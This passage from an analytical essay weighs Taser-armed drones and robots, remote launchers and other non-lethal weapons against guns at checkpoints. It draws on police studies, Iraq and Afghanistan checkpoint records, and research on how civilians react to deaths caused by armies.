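Less than three weeks after the vote, Smith announced Taser drones for stopping school shootings. A gunman had just killed 21 children and teachers in Uvalde, Texas. According to Fortune (2022), Smith suggested that the drone might carry up to four darts and ram the attacker if they failed. The board had never evaluated this use. Friedman and colleagues point out that mass shooters often wear body armour and that a drone can't open a door. Axon proposed cutting openings in doors to let the drone through. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned. Axon paused the programme, and Smith said in a statement in Government Fleet that the school drone was "an idea, not a product".

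Axon remained interested in the Taser drone after the pause. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that in 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, and that a spokesperson said the company was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing for sale. Axon also estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but did not share its analysis. If that estimate is right and the drone's Taser worked 70% of the time, it would prevent about 40% of deaths in police shootings.

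In October 2025 Axon was still developing a Taser drone. Its president, Josh Isner, described drones that would wait on school roofs and fly to an attacker by themselves, while police decided whether to use force, according to TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing, the $630M Prepared acquisition* (2025). A year later, Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026) reported a $1.2 billion deal covering the United States and Canada. If Axon finishes the Taser drone, it will have many customers who already buy drones from it.

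### Remote launchers in the West Bank

The Israeli army has gone further with other non-lethal ammunition. In 2022 it mounted a remotely aimed launcher over a roadblock on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank. The launcher can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army said it would fire only sponge rounds during the trial and that the plans did not include live bullets, according to AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*.

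*Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (McNeil, 2022) also describes a pair of these turrets above the Al-Aroub refugee camp. Soldiers in a guard tower choose a target on a screen and press a button. Software tracks the person and accounts for wind, distance and movement before the weapon fires. The chief executive of the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, said there was always "a man in the loop". The army said soldiers could aim at less sensitive parts of the body and avoid bystanders.

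Both of Hilliker's remedies were therefore in place, and residents still resented the machines. People in Al-Aroub said the turrets fired without warning and had repeatedly covered the camp in gas. A shopkeeper said residents no longer opened their doors or windows. In Hebron, the activist Issa Amro objected that the army was testing a weapon on civilians, and he feared that someone might misuse or hack it. Sponge rounds can also cause serious injuries and occasionally kill.

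Nobody in these reports died from the launchers' fire, so the remedies may have done what Hilliker wanted. But a gas launcher that soldiers fire almost every night affects a town differently from a gun they fire once a year. The accounts don't prove that remote control made the army fire more, because soldiers on foot also use tear gas and there is no count of its use from before the turrets arrived. Better aim also helps little with gas, which drifts into homes regardless of whom the soldier targeted.

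In 2018, a drone dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital in Gaza, according to a UN inquiry cited by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations and Physicians for Human Rights.

### How much more often people use a gentler weapon

Police research has tested whether officers use more force when they have a Taser, with mixed results. Friedman and colleagues describe three studies that tried to isolate the effect:

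- **Chicago.** Officers with Tasers used them where they would previously have used moderate force, little force or none. Force of all kinds rose by 10%, and officers fired their guns no less often. Use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials in 2012.
- **Las Vegas.** In a training exercise, officers replaced both moderate and more serious force with Tasers. They knew that they were in no danger, so they may have found it easier to leave their guns alone.
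- **United Kingdom.** Officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers than on shifts without them. But the researchers did not choose at random who carried one, and more aggressive officers may have volunteered first.

The model of Hilliker's remedies assumed that soldiers would use a non-lethal weapon five times as often as a gun. That is a much bigger increase than the police figures of 10% and 23%, but those cover all force, including batons and bare hands. American police shock tens of thousands of people a year with Tasers and shoot dead just over 1,000. A guard robot can't grab people, so five times could be too low if soldiers let it use a Taser on everyone who ignores a shout.

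In the model, a gun fired with human approval killed seven harmless people, while the non-lethal weapon killed 0.2 when soldiers used it equally often. Soldiers would have to use the non-lethal weapon 35 times as often to kill seven. They would have shocked 700 harmless people by that point, and the army would probably have lost the town's support well before then.

Training seems to matter, judging by Chicago, and so do orders. A commander could forbid soldiers to use the Taser on anyone they would not otherwise have shot. Such an order would reduce Taser use, but soldiers would have to obey it even when a drunk teenager had been throwing stones at the robot for an hour.

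### The Dallas robot

A case from Dallas raises the question of whether distance makes people more restrained. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson opened fire on police at a protest, killed five officers and retreated into a college building. After negotiations failed, police sent in a bomb-disposal robot carrying a pound of C-4 and detonated the explosive beside him. In *Explosives Used on US Police Robot to Kill*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said it knew of no earlier case in which American police had killed a suspect this way. It did not count the robot as an autonomous weapon, because people appeared to have controlled both its movements and the explosion.

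A remote machine ought to make killing less necessary, as Riggs argued for robot sentries. A police officer facing a rifle may have to shoot first to survive, but an operator behind a wall needs another reason to kill, such as danger to someone else. Police in Dallas had such a reason because Johnson was still exchanging fire with them and said he had planted bombs. The police chief also said that other options "would have exposed our officers to great danger". The danger to officers is a good reason to send a robot, but a weaker reason to arm it with explosives.

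Pietrucha, an American air force colonel, defends the decision in *This is Not the Killer Robot You're Looking For* (2016). Pietrucha regards the robot as an ordinary tool that put a small charge in exactly the right place, and praises the police for their restraint while they were taking casualties. German soldiers did something similar in the Second World War, when they steered small tracked mines by cable. Pietrucha gives a fair reply to headlines about killer robots, but doesn't explain why the robot carried a bomb instead of tear gas, an alternative mentioned in a response below Heather Roff's essay on the blog Duck of Minerva.

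Roff doubts that distance makes operators more restrained. They can still be frightened and angry, and remote killing may feel less like killing. She cites experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene in which people imagined sacrificing one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Only 31% would push the person off a footbridge by hand, but 63% would drop them from it with a remote switch.

The experiment shows that physical contact puts people off killing, but it is a poor model of the Dallas case. Its participants were in no danger, so it couldn't measure how much more restrained people become when a robot keeps them out of danger. They also had no gentler option. A better test would put officers in a simulated standoff, some in person and some through a robot, and give all of them both a gun and a Taser. Until someone runs that test, both effects are plausible, and which is stronger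 may depend on how frightened the operator would have been in person.

A Taser might not have ended the 2016 Dallas standoff. The robot would have had to get within 25 feet of a man with a rifle and a protected position, and officers would then have had seconds to reach him. But if the attempt had failed, the police would have lost only the robot. They improvised their bomb during the standoff, and could have used a non-lethal weapon instead only if someone had prepared one beforehand.

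### Whom a Taser robot could stop

The military tradeoff of using a Taser depends mostly on who is approaching. The table shows how the Taser's range and known weaknesses would matter against people who might approach a guarded gate.

| Who approaches | Could a Taser robot replace a gun? |
|---|---|
| One person on foot, unarmed or with a knife, in light clothes | Often, if soldiers can reach them within seconds |
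| One person in a thick coat | Sometimes, though it may take several darts |
| Someone in body armour | Rarely, unless the darts hit unprotected skin |
| Someone with a rifle 100 metres away | No, because the target is far out of range |
| A group that rushes the gate | No, because ten darts can connect with five people at most, and in practice fewer |
| A driver in a moving car | No, because metal and glass stop the darts and the car would keep rolling anyway |
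| Someone with a bomb under their clothes | Perhaps, but clenched muscles might press the trigger |

A Taser robot would therefore suit a fence, a prison camp or a pedestrian entrance better than a road. If a confused man climbed over a barrier, the robot could stop him where a nervous sentry might have shot him. It could not stop the schoolteacher's car, so a commander would have to combine it with concrete blocks or a longer-range warning, such as lights or lasers. A Taser would be practically useless on a battlefield, where almost every enemy has a rifle.

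Police experience suggests that Tasers would fail in between a fifth and almost half of uses, even against people on foot. The earlier model, in which half of all attackers got past the non-lethal weapon, may therefore be only slightly too pessimistic for lone attackers with knives, but it is far too optimistic for cars. In either case, soldiers will want a gun as backup, so they also need a rule for what to do when the Taser fails. If the robot stands 50 metres in front of them, a runner who gets past it needs ten seconds to reach them, which gives them time to look again before anyone shoots.

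### Approval for each shot

A mistaken shock is much less serious than a mistaken bullet, so a commander might let the robot fire its Taser by itself. Axon's ethics board ruled this out for ION. It required a person to decide on each use and would not accept a standing instruction to fire, for example, at anyone holding a gun. It also wanted the weapon locked until a supervisor confirmed that the shot complied with the rules, and it wanted the operator to be at the scene.

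The strongest reason to require human approval is the number of people the robot might shock. An autonomous Taser at a busy gate could shock every child who runs after a ball, and each mistake would seem too minor to justify switching it off. Even a small risk of death per shock adds up over thousands of uses. A person who is shocked may also fall onto concrete, and if soldiers are nearby, a failed shock can lead to a fatal shooting.

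Waiting for approval also delays a Taser less than it delays a gun. Suppose the operator sees someone 100 metres away running towards the robot at 5 metres per second. The runner takes about 17 seconds to come within the Taser's range. Sensing, the link to the operator, a four-second decision and the link back take 6 seconds in total, so approval arrives before the robot could fire anyway. If someone appears around a corner 10 metres away, approval will come too late, but losing the robot is acceptable if the soldiers are well behind it.

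Requiring a new approval for every dart would make less sense. TASER 10 needs at least two darts, and the video delay makes it harder for a remote operator to aim each one at a moving person. Once an operator had selected the person, a robot could aim and fire the second and third darts itself, much as the Hebron launcher times its own shot. The approval should cover only that person and last only a few seconds, so that the robot needs new approval if the person stops or raises their hands.

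Waiting is harder to justify when an attacker is already killing people, because another person may die with each second of delay. Axon designed its school drone for that situation, but even then Isner wants police to decide when it fires.

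## Checkpoint shootings in Iraq and Afghanistan

American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan had to decide thousands of times whether to fire on an approaching car. Suicide bombers used cars against checkpoints and convoys, so a driver who didn't slow down might be seconds away from killing everyone nearby. In March 2006, a gunner near Fallujah fired on a car that turned out to be full of explosives. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, the second most senior American general in Iraq, told Stars and Stripes (2006) that "a whole bunch of people" would otherwise have died.

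Far more often, the driver was harmless. In September 2008 a pickup truck approached an American convoy in north-western Iraq. The soldiers shouted, waved, showed their weapons and fired warning shots. The elderly driver had cataracts and apparently saw none of the signals. When he realised he was under fire he tried to stop, but his brakes were poor, and the soldiers shot him dead. The case comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Hundreds of civilians gunned down at checkpoints* (2011), which drew on secret American military logs.

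Soldiers were supposed to go through an escalation of force before shooting. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) gives a five-step version: shout or signal, shock with a spotlight or dazzling laser, show the weapon, take a split second to look again, and shoot. This version was a way to find out whether people were hostile, whereas an older one set out how much force to use against people who had already shown hostility. The Department of Defense's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010) warned that soldiers trained only for the older purpose might shoot people simply for disobeying a signal. Of 43 incidents in Afghanistan in early 2010, only four involved clear hostility from the start.

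An Army lawyer told the Harvard researchers that when a car keeps speeding after a warning shot, soldiers conclude that the driver has seen the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose. Other interviewees had met drivers who had the radio on, were using a phone, had forgotten their glasses or were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. An Iraqi interpreter said that people drove fast because of kidnappers and car bombs.

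Ignoring a warning can be weak evidence that a driver is a bomber. Suppose, hypothetically, that one car in 1,000 carries a bomb, all bombers ignore the warning, and 2% of harmless drivers miss it. About 20 harmless cars then fail to stop for every bomber, so a soldier who shoots at all of them is wrong about 95% of the time. If a clearer warning meant that only 0.2% of harmless drivers missed it, there would be about two harmless cars for every bomber. Fewer harmless drivers would be in danger, and the soldier would have better reason to suspect those who still didn't stop.

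### Deaths before and after the procedures changed

The logs cover 13,963 incidents at checkpoints and near convoys in Iraq from 2004 to 2009. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 681 civilians and 120 insurgents killed in them, and at least 30 of the dead were children. Soldiers logged their own shootings, so any mislabelling of the dead probably understated the civilian share.

Commanders began to track these incidents in July 2005 and tightened procedures over the following year. Chiarelli ordered investigations of all serious casualties and wanted gunners to count the people in each vehicle, because suicide bombers usually drove alone. Macdonald (2006) reported the military's own figures, which showed a steep fall in deaths. The table compares these figures with other counts, using weekly averages calculated from the totals where necessary.

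| Place and period | Source | Civilians killed per week |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2005 | Macdonald | 7 |
| Iraq, eight weeks to March 2006 | Stars and Stripes | About 4 |
| Iraq, June 2006 | Macdonald | 1 |
| Iraq, May 2006 to end of 2009 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 1.7 |
| Afghanistan, 2008 to 2013 | UN figures in Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic | 0.7 |

Early in 2006 there were about 70 incidents a week, and 5% of them ended in a civilian's death. In one week that June there were about 50, and at one death a week, 2% would have been fatal. Deaths seem to have fallen mostly because soldiers killed people in a smaller share of encounters, rather than because there were fewer encounters. But one week is weak evidence, and the later average of 1.7 deaths a week suggests that June 2006 had unusually few deaths.

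The Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a paper for the US Joint Staff, reported that what the military had learned at Iraqi checkpoints did not appear to reach Afghanistan. *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints* (Oppel, March 2010) reported that troops had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 in checkpoint shootings since the previous summer. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, said that "to my knowledge, none has ever proven to be a threat". The fuller quotation in Talking Points Memo's *Candor* indicates that he was not criticising the soldiers.

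Oppel reported in *Shootings of Afghans on Rise at Checkpoints* (2010) that by May 2010, these shootings had caused 42% of that year's civilian deaths and injuries from Western forces, more than any other type of incident. At least 28 Afghans had died in them by then. Under new guidelines, troops were to consult village elders, leave more room at checkpoints and practise decisions not to shoot. The UN counted 45 deaths for the whole year, so if the two counts are comparable, deaths slowed considerably after the guidelines. But the UN also counted shootings by Afghan forces, and its later totals of 38, 14 and 31 show no steady decline.

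The Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper found that the wider effort to protect civilians in Afghanistan, which also covered air strikes and training, did not appear to hurt the mission and did not increase the force's own casualties. This matters for Hilliker's rule, which assumes that commanders must trade soldiers' lives for public support. But the finding is about restraint by soldiers, and does not show what would happen if the person deciding were at the other end of a radio link.

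### One hundred metres at 50 km/h

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second and covers 100 metres in 7.2 seconds. The timeline below uses the delays from the first gate example: one second for sensing, half a second each way for the link and one second for the gun. It also assumes that the operator takes one second to switch on a warning light and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react.

| Time | Distance to the gate | Event |
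|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | The car comes into view |
| 1.5 s | 79 m | The operator sees it on the screen |
| 2.5 s | 65 m | The operator orders the warning |
| 3.0 s | 58 m | The light comes on |
| 4.5 s | 38 m | An attentive driver starts to brake |
| 5.0 s | 31 m | The screen shows whether the car is braking |
| 5.7 s | 21 m | Last chance to order a shot |
| 6.2 s | 14 m | The order reaches the gun |
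| 7.2 s | 0 m | The shot takes effect as the car arrives |

The operator has 0.7 seconds to tell a bomber from a driver who is slow to brake. The real limit is shorter, because a bomb can kill people before it reaches the gate and a car keeps rolling after its driver is dead. The signals' four trips over the link take two seconds in total. A soldier at the gate could use those two seconds to watch the car, but would be in more danger.

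If the operator waits to see the driver's response, each further warning takes 3.5 seconds, during which the car travels 49 metres. Three warnings followed by a four-second decision would need 17.5 seconds and 243 metres. If concrete barriers hold the car to 20 km/h, it takes 18 seconds to cover the original 100 metres, so barriers can add more time for warnings and a decision than a faster radio link.

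A Taser can't stop a moving car, and a car approaching a checkpoint at speed comes within its range only in the last second. Shooting at the car instead of the driver can also kill civilians. In Ramadi in June 2005, a car with 11 civilians inside approached a checkpoint at 40 to 45 miles per hour, fast enough to cover 100 metres in 5 to 5.6 seconds. Marines tried hand signals, then fired at the front grille to disable the car when it was about 100 metres away, and then fired at the driver. Seven people died, including two children. According to the military log, the family had put the children on the floor, and the shots at the grille probably passed through the car at that height.

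### Signs, barriers and warning lasers

Some early checkpoints gave drivers almost no chance to understand what soldiers wanted. In a case described by Human Rights Watch (2003), a father drove up in the dark to a checkpoint with no visible signs or lights, and soldiers opened fire, killing him and three of his children. Two years after commanders had identified such problems, Human Rights Watch (2005) found that American forces still weren't taking basic precautions. Proposals in the Los Angeles Times' *An Army That Learns From Its Mistakes* included using signs with international symbols and reconsidering whether one soldier should handle both the spotlight and the gun.

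Officers also asked for cones, sawhorses and spike mats to block the road well ahead of a convoy. The military's figures don't separate the effect of these barriers from that of better training or stricter investigations.

In 2006 the Army began fitting thousands of rifles in Iraq with green lasers that dazzle drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *A Safer Weapon, With Risks* gives the manufacturer's figures. The beam is about 16 inches (40 cm) wide at 110 yards (100 metres), and the laser is a strong deterrent at up to 328 yards (300 metres) but can harm the eyes at about 75 yards (69 metres) or less. In the timeline above, the light comes on when the car is 58 metres away, which is within that harmful range. Stars and Stripes (2009) reported that the Marines were about to get a version that would dim or switch off if anyone came within 65 metres. That would protect the driver's eyes, but if the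 operator was slow to react, the warning would fade or stop when it was most urgent.

One of the first soldiers to use the laser pointed it at a car that had ignored shouts, and the driver pulled over. But the Department of Defense study had no count of drivers who stopped because of a warning, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Deaths in Iraq had also fallen from seven a week to four by January 2006, before the lasers were in wide use. Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch likewise said in 2009 that it wasn't clear that the lasers alone explained the improvement.

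The lasers also injured the soldiers who used them. From November 2008 to mid-2009, one command in Iraq recorded 64 laser incidents and 45 injured soldiers, two of them permanently. One of the two had shone the laser through a bulletproof window at an approaching vehicle, and the beam reflected into his eye. *Treat lasers as weapons, experts say* (Vanklompenberg, 2010) reported that units were putting the lasers away by February 2010.

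The US Army's *Flash -- Sizzle -- Dark Spot* mentions only 16 accident reports of laser eye injuries for fiscal years 2009 and 2010, far fewer than the single command had recorded. Many injuries were evidently never reported to the Army's safety centre. Even less is known about injuries to Iraqis. The military said it knew of none, but Baghdad hospitals and human rights campaigners had no reliable estimates. Soldiers were supposed to shine the lasers into windscreens only in dire circumstances, yet on three patrols in Baghdad they did so for what looked like routine traffic control.

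A driver also has to know what the light means. Canadian troops in Afghanistan asked some local people about green dazzlers before issuing them, and the Afghans were confused because green means go. Other units used white lights, so a driver who had learned the signals in one district could misread them in the next. The Department of Defense study recommended standardizing the signals, as Europe has done with road signs.

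Restricting warning shots can also endanger civilians. Chiarelli worried that the shots ricochet and kill people. But after the coalition restricted them in Afghanistan, the regional command in the south believed that civilian casualties had risen because soldiers had fewer options before shooting to kill.

### Military assessments of non-lethal weapons

Soldiers in Afghanistan told the Department of Defense researchers that they wanted more non-lethal tools, but much of what they received was better suited to riots. The Marine Corps was sending plastic shields and shin guards, which don't help troops judge a distant driver's intentions. Troops also found that others had already "picked clean" the equipment kits. They preferred something that fitted on a rifle, so that they would not have to put the rifle down and pick it up again if the non-lethal weapon failed.

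Non-lethal weapons worked better against people who were openly hostile but not very dangerous. Two of the four such incidents in early 2010 ended without civilian casualties, partly because soldiers used paintball guns.

A 2014 study by the NATO-led force in Afghanistan gives a reason not to expect too much of non-lethal weapons. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's summary of the study's statistics, the problem in escalation-of-force incidents was how soldiers assessed threats, not the type of weapon they used. This supports reducing one term in the formula for deaths at the gate, the chance that a soldier fires at a harmless person. The type of weapon still matters, because a sponge round fired by mistake kills less often than a bullet.

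To address both problems, the Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper recommended work on non-lethal munitions that work at medium range, and on better warning devices, sharper imagery and night vision to help soldiers identify people. ALSSA's *Nonlethal Weapons (NLW)* (2025), a more recent manual for the US Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Coast Guard, describes non-lethal weapons as an additional option that complements lethal force, not as a replacement for guns. Hilliker's idea of using a Taser in place of a gun would go further.

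### The heat ray in Afghanistan

The Active Denial System is a heat ray that drives people away with an invisible beam of millimetre waves. According to the BBC's *US withdraws 'heat ray' gun from Afghanistan*, the beam reaches more than 500 metres, and the US military had tested it over 11,000 times on about 700 volunteers. The military put the chance of injury at 0.1%. Defense Industry Daily reports two second-degree burns among the volunteers.

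In 2010 the United States sent the system to Afghanistan, then shipped it home unused. A spokesman for the NATO-led force said only that commanders had not approved the operational need for it. Jason Sigger, a blogger quoted in *So-called Wonder Weapon given the sack*, attributed the decision more to policy and perception than to technical faults.

The ray could have caused a communications problem. *AFRL research yields nonlethal Active Denial System* (Hengst, 2008) reports that Air Force researchers had found that millimetre waves do not promote cancer or cause reproductive problems. But to believe this, Afghans would have had to trust the army that was pointing the beam at them, and the Taliban could have blamed the beam for any later illness or miscarriage. There is less room for rumours about the cause of a bullet wound. The volunteers also knew what the pain was and how to escape it,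 whereas a driver who suddenly felt burning might accelerate.

Nobody used the ray in Afghanistan, so how Afghans would have reacted is unknown, and commanders may simply have had no use for it. Somalia is a clearer example of public perception limiting a non-lethal weapon. The Los Angeles Times, citing Human Rights Watch, reports that US Marines planned to try out tactical lasers there in the mid-1990s, but the military curtailed their use at the last minute for "humane reasons". The Marines still had their rifles, which were much more likely to kill. When Chiarelli introduced lasers in Iraq a decade later, he replied to critics that "bullets are less safe".

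### When a robot can afford to wait

Arkin and Riggs both argued that a robot can hold its fire when only the robot is in danger. It can even let an armed stranger shoot first, and return fire once the shot has shown that the stranger is hostile.

The rules of engagement would have to change for this to work. The American rules of 2005 let troops fire in self-defence at a "threat of imminent use of force", where imminent does not necessarily mean immediate. They also let troops defend designated property. If a commander designated the robot, an operator could shoot a driver to protect it, and the robot's main advantage would disappear.

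Holding fire until an attacker commits a hostile act is harder with a car bomber than with a gunman, because the bomber's first hostile act is the explosion. If the robot stands alone on an empty road, only the bomber dies, but if people are queuing beside it or soldiers are sheltering just behind it, the explosion may kill or injure them too.

The Iraq logs allow a rough estimate of when holding fire would lead to more deaths than it prevented. Suppose it would have spared all 681 civilians but let through 120 separate attacks, one for each insurgent killed. It would have saved lives overall if the average attack killed fewer than 5.7 people. But there may have been more than 120 attacks, since some attackers may have survived. An unnamed intelligence source told Macdonald that less than 2% of incidents in 2005 had involved an actual threat. If 2% of the 13,963 incidents had been attacks,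 there would have been 279, and the threshold would fall to 2.4 deaths per attack, which a car bomb in a queue could easily exceed.

The robot should therefore stand well ahead of the gate, and cars should approach it one at a time. Soldiers further back could keep their weapons as a second line of defence. A driver who swerves around a robot blocking the road is more likely to be hostile than one who misses a hand signal, although the car's brakes may have failed. Convoys are harder because the soldiers move with the traffic, so a robot could create distance only by driving some way ahead of or behind them.

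### McLain's non-lethal robots and armed humans

Jeremy McLain, an engineer at Picatinny Arsenal who had earlier developed non-lethal weapons there, suggests a similar division of labour in *Full-Auto Teddy Bear* (2018). Autonomous robots would use non-lethal weapons, while the humans who work with them would keep the lethal ones. McLain argues that killing in combat is justified by a person's need to defend their own life, a need that a robot does not have. Because non-lethal effects are reversible, a robot might be allowed to act with less certainty than a soldier needs before shooting.

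McLain gives the example of checkpoints, where troops shoot some drivers who fail to stop because they don't understand the instructions. An autonomous checkpoint could warn drivers while they are further from the troops and use less lethal means. Inside buildings, early robots would locate people. Later ones would breach doors and guard stairwells, and eventually robots would clear rooms by themselves with non-lethal weapons.

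The car's timeline supports at least the first part of this. If the robot switches on the warning light without the operator's approval, the light comes on after one second instead of three, when the car is still 86 metres away and outside the hazardous range of a laser. The operator then has 2.7 seconds instead of 0.7 to judge the driver's response before deciding whether to shoot. If the robot gives a warning by mistake, the driver is exposed only to a moment of glare.

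The case for letting robots act on weaker evidence is less convincing when the weapon hurts people. McLain does not name a non-lethal weapon that would stop a car whose driver ignores the warning. He expects robots to set up checkpoints in more places than troops could staff, so total deaths could rise even if each checkpoint became safer.

McLain also aims to do more than protect civilians. In the paper's subtitle, he proposes to increase "overall 'lethality'", by which he means a unit's effectiveness. He suggests using non-lethal weapons to drive enemy fighters into "kill boxes", areas where other weapons would attack them. Civilians fleeing the same gas or noise could end up there too. The simulations and experiments he recommends would need to count civilians who flee in the wrong direction as well as those the robot hits.

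## Studies of how people react to civilian deaths

Hilliker's case for human control depends on a prediction that people will react worse when an autonomous robot kills a civilian than when a soldier does. The earlier examples expressed this difference as a multiplier, *k*, with an invented value of three.

Civilian deaths could provoke a reaction among the population where they occur, the attacking country's public or people in third countries. Researchers have studied local populations mostly through wartime records and interviews, and the attacking country's public through surveys about hypothetical strikes. The wartime studies don't compare robots with soldiers, but they give some idea of how much an ordinary civilian death harms an army, which is the quantity that *k* would multiply.

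### Attacks after civilian deaths in Iraq

In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro examined whether Iraqi insurgents attacked more often after the US-led Coalition killed civilians. They followed each of Iraq's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. Their figures for civilian deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a nonprofit organisation that collects media, hospital and morgue reports, and their data on 168,730 attacks came from Coalition records.

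Heavy fighting produces both more attacks and more dead civilians, so a simple correlation would show very little. Condra and Shapiro therefore compared changes:

*change in attacks this week = a × change in civilians killed by the Coalition last week + b × change in civilians killed by insurgents last week + other factors*

They argue that *a* and *b* measure real effects because luck largely determines whether a stray bullet hits someone. The number of attacks in a district correlated strongly from one week to the next (0.95), but the number of civilians the Coalition killed barely did (0.04).

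They also matched weeks in districts with similar recent levels and trends of violence, and compared what happened after the Coalition or the insurgents killed civilians. The table gives the change in attacks per 100,000 people in the following week for each civilian killed.

| Method | Killed by the Coalition | Killed by insurgents |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on weekly changes | +0.0027 | −0.017 |
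| Matched weeks | +0.16 | −0.019 (not statistically significant) |

Both methods link Coalition killings of civilians to more attacks the following week, but their estimates differ greatly in size. In a district of average size, with about 277,000 people, the matched estimate implies roughly one extra attack for every two civilians killed, while the regression implies one for every 130. The methods also give different results on whether Coalition or insurgent killings had the larger effect. Condra and Shapiro note that the methods use different samples, and they rely on the matched figure when they describe the size of the Coalition's effect. A few weeks with very many deaths may have lowered the regression estimate.

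The increase lasted two to five weeks. Future killings did not predict current attacks, although they might have if killings and attacks had merely followed the same trend. One of the other tests leaves some doubt, because Coalition units may have killed more civilians in places where they already expected trouble.

Condra and Shapiro think that residents punished the Coalition by withholding information. This fits the pattern of attacks after Coalition killings, when shootings and roadside bombs became more common but indirect fire, such as rockets, became less common. A neighbour's tip is more dangerous to someone burying a bomb beside a road than to a rocket crew far from its target. If the killings had mainly brought the insurgents new recruits, rocket fire should probably have risen too. Shaver and Shapiro (2016), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, tested the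 explanation more directly with declassified data on tips to Coalition forces. Tips fell after government forces killed civilians and rose after insurgents did.

Hilliker's rule weighs soldiers' lives against public support, but these results suggest that losing support also leads to more soldiers' deaths. In the simple model of the proposal, human approval saved seven civilians but let through attackers who killed ten soldiers. According to the matched estimate, killing those seven civilians would have led to about three extra attacks in the next week, and 15 over five weeks if the effect did not fade. Preventing those attacks might save some soldiers, which would partly offset the ten deaths. But according to the regression, killing the seven civilians would have made almost no difference to the number of attacks.

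### Blame in Afghan villages

Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, studied what people thought of each side, which tips and attacks don't show. They interviewed 2,754 men in 204 villages in five provinces of Afghanistan where most people were Pashtun and the Taliban insurgency was strongest. Villagers might have been afraid to say which side they supported, so the interviewers asked about four political reforms, including changes to prisons and measures against corruption. They told one randomly chosen group that the Taliban supported the reforms, told another that ISAF, the NATO-led force, supported them, and mentioned no endorsement to the rest. If the Taliban's name made a reform more popular, the men presumably liked the Taliban.

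Men who reported that ISAF had harmed them or their families supported ISAF less and the Taliban more. Men who reported harm from the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less and did not support ISAF more. Harm by ISAF increased support for the Taliban by 0.42 standard deviations more than harm by the Taliban increased support for ISAF. A standard deviation here is the typical spread of the men's views on the reforms. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.81. Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) report the same asymmetry in the journal version of the study.

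Lyall and colleagues attribute it to intergroup bias, the tendency to excuse harm by one's own group as forced by circumstances and to treat harm by outsiders as evidence of bad character. The men also rated how often each side took precautions to avoid hurting civilians, from 0 (never) to 3 (always). The Taliban averaged 1.92 and ISAF 0.56, although in 2010 the Taliban killed an estimated 2,080 civilians and ISAF 440.

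Results from Sunni areas of Iraq, where the insurgency was most popular, look similar. In Condra and Shapiro's matched comparison, each civilian killed by the Coalition there led to 0.38 extra attacks per 100,000 people, more than twice the national figure. Killings by insurgents had no clear effect.

Some of the Afghan result may reflect opinions the men already held. They reported the harm themselves, and it could include property damage. A man who already hated ISAF might blame it for a wall that collapsed in a battle the Taliban had started. In its records, ISAF attributed 89% of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban, yet 37% of the men reported harm from ISAF and 33% from the Taliban. Lyall and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between attitudes and the violence or civilian casualties recorded nearby.

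If blame depends so much on who did the harm, local people may care more about which army owns a robot than about whether a person approved its shot. Villagers who rate a foreign force's care for civilians at 0.56 out of 3 have little trust to lose, and they may not believe an officer who says a human operator made an honest mistake. A robot might still make things worse if, as Shay feared, villagers took it as further proof that the foreigners didn't care about them. Nobody asked the men about robots, so *k* in these villages could be close to one or well above it.

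What an army does after harming civilians may also affect how they react. ISAF typically paid about $2,500 to people it had harmed. Among men who reported harm by ISAF, those it later approached were 0.91 standard deviations less inclined towards the Taliban than those it did not approach, which nearly cancelled the effect of the harm. But ISAF approached only 16% of the men, whereas the Taliban approached over 60% of those they had harmed. ISAF's units were less likely to return to villages where they expected armed resistance, so the payments may look more effective than they were. Even so, an army that sends armed robots should plan who will visit the family after a mistake, because the visit is harder to arrange when nobody is near the robot.

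### Opinion in the attacking country

Later polls have mostly matched the early survey from Arkin's project, in which most respondents rejected killing by autonomous robots. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) cites a poll in which about 55% of American adults opposed autonomous weapons and international Ipsos polls in which about 61% of respondents did.

Poll results on AI weapons depend on how the question is worded. In a Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 48% of Americans opposed developing AI weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed if people thought another country was developing them. Rocco's *New Poll* reports that 75% of Americans agreed in March 2026 that decisions to kill in war should involve human judgement "rather than being left entirely to AI systems". The word "entirely" makes that statement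 easy to agree with, and the poll came from an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Michael Horowitz pointed out in Duck of Minerva's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that people who oppose all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so opposition in a poll can reflect a dislike of weapons rather than of autonomy.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka avoided this problem by making people choose between two weapons. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgency in Nigeria. The commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. One drone has a human pilot who "decides which target to hit with the missile", and the other has a computer program that decides without further human input. The researchers randomly varied what people read about each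 drone's risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

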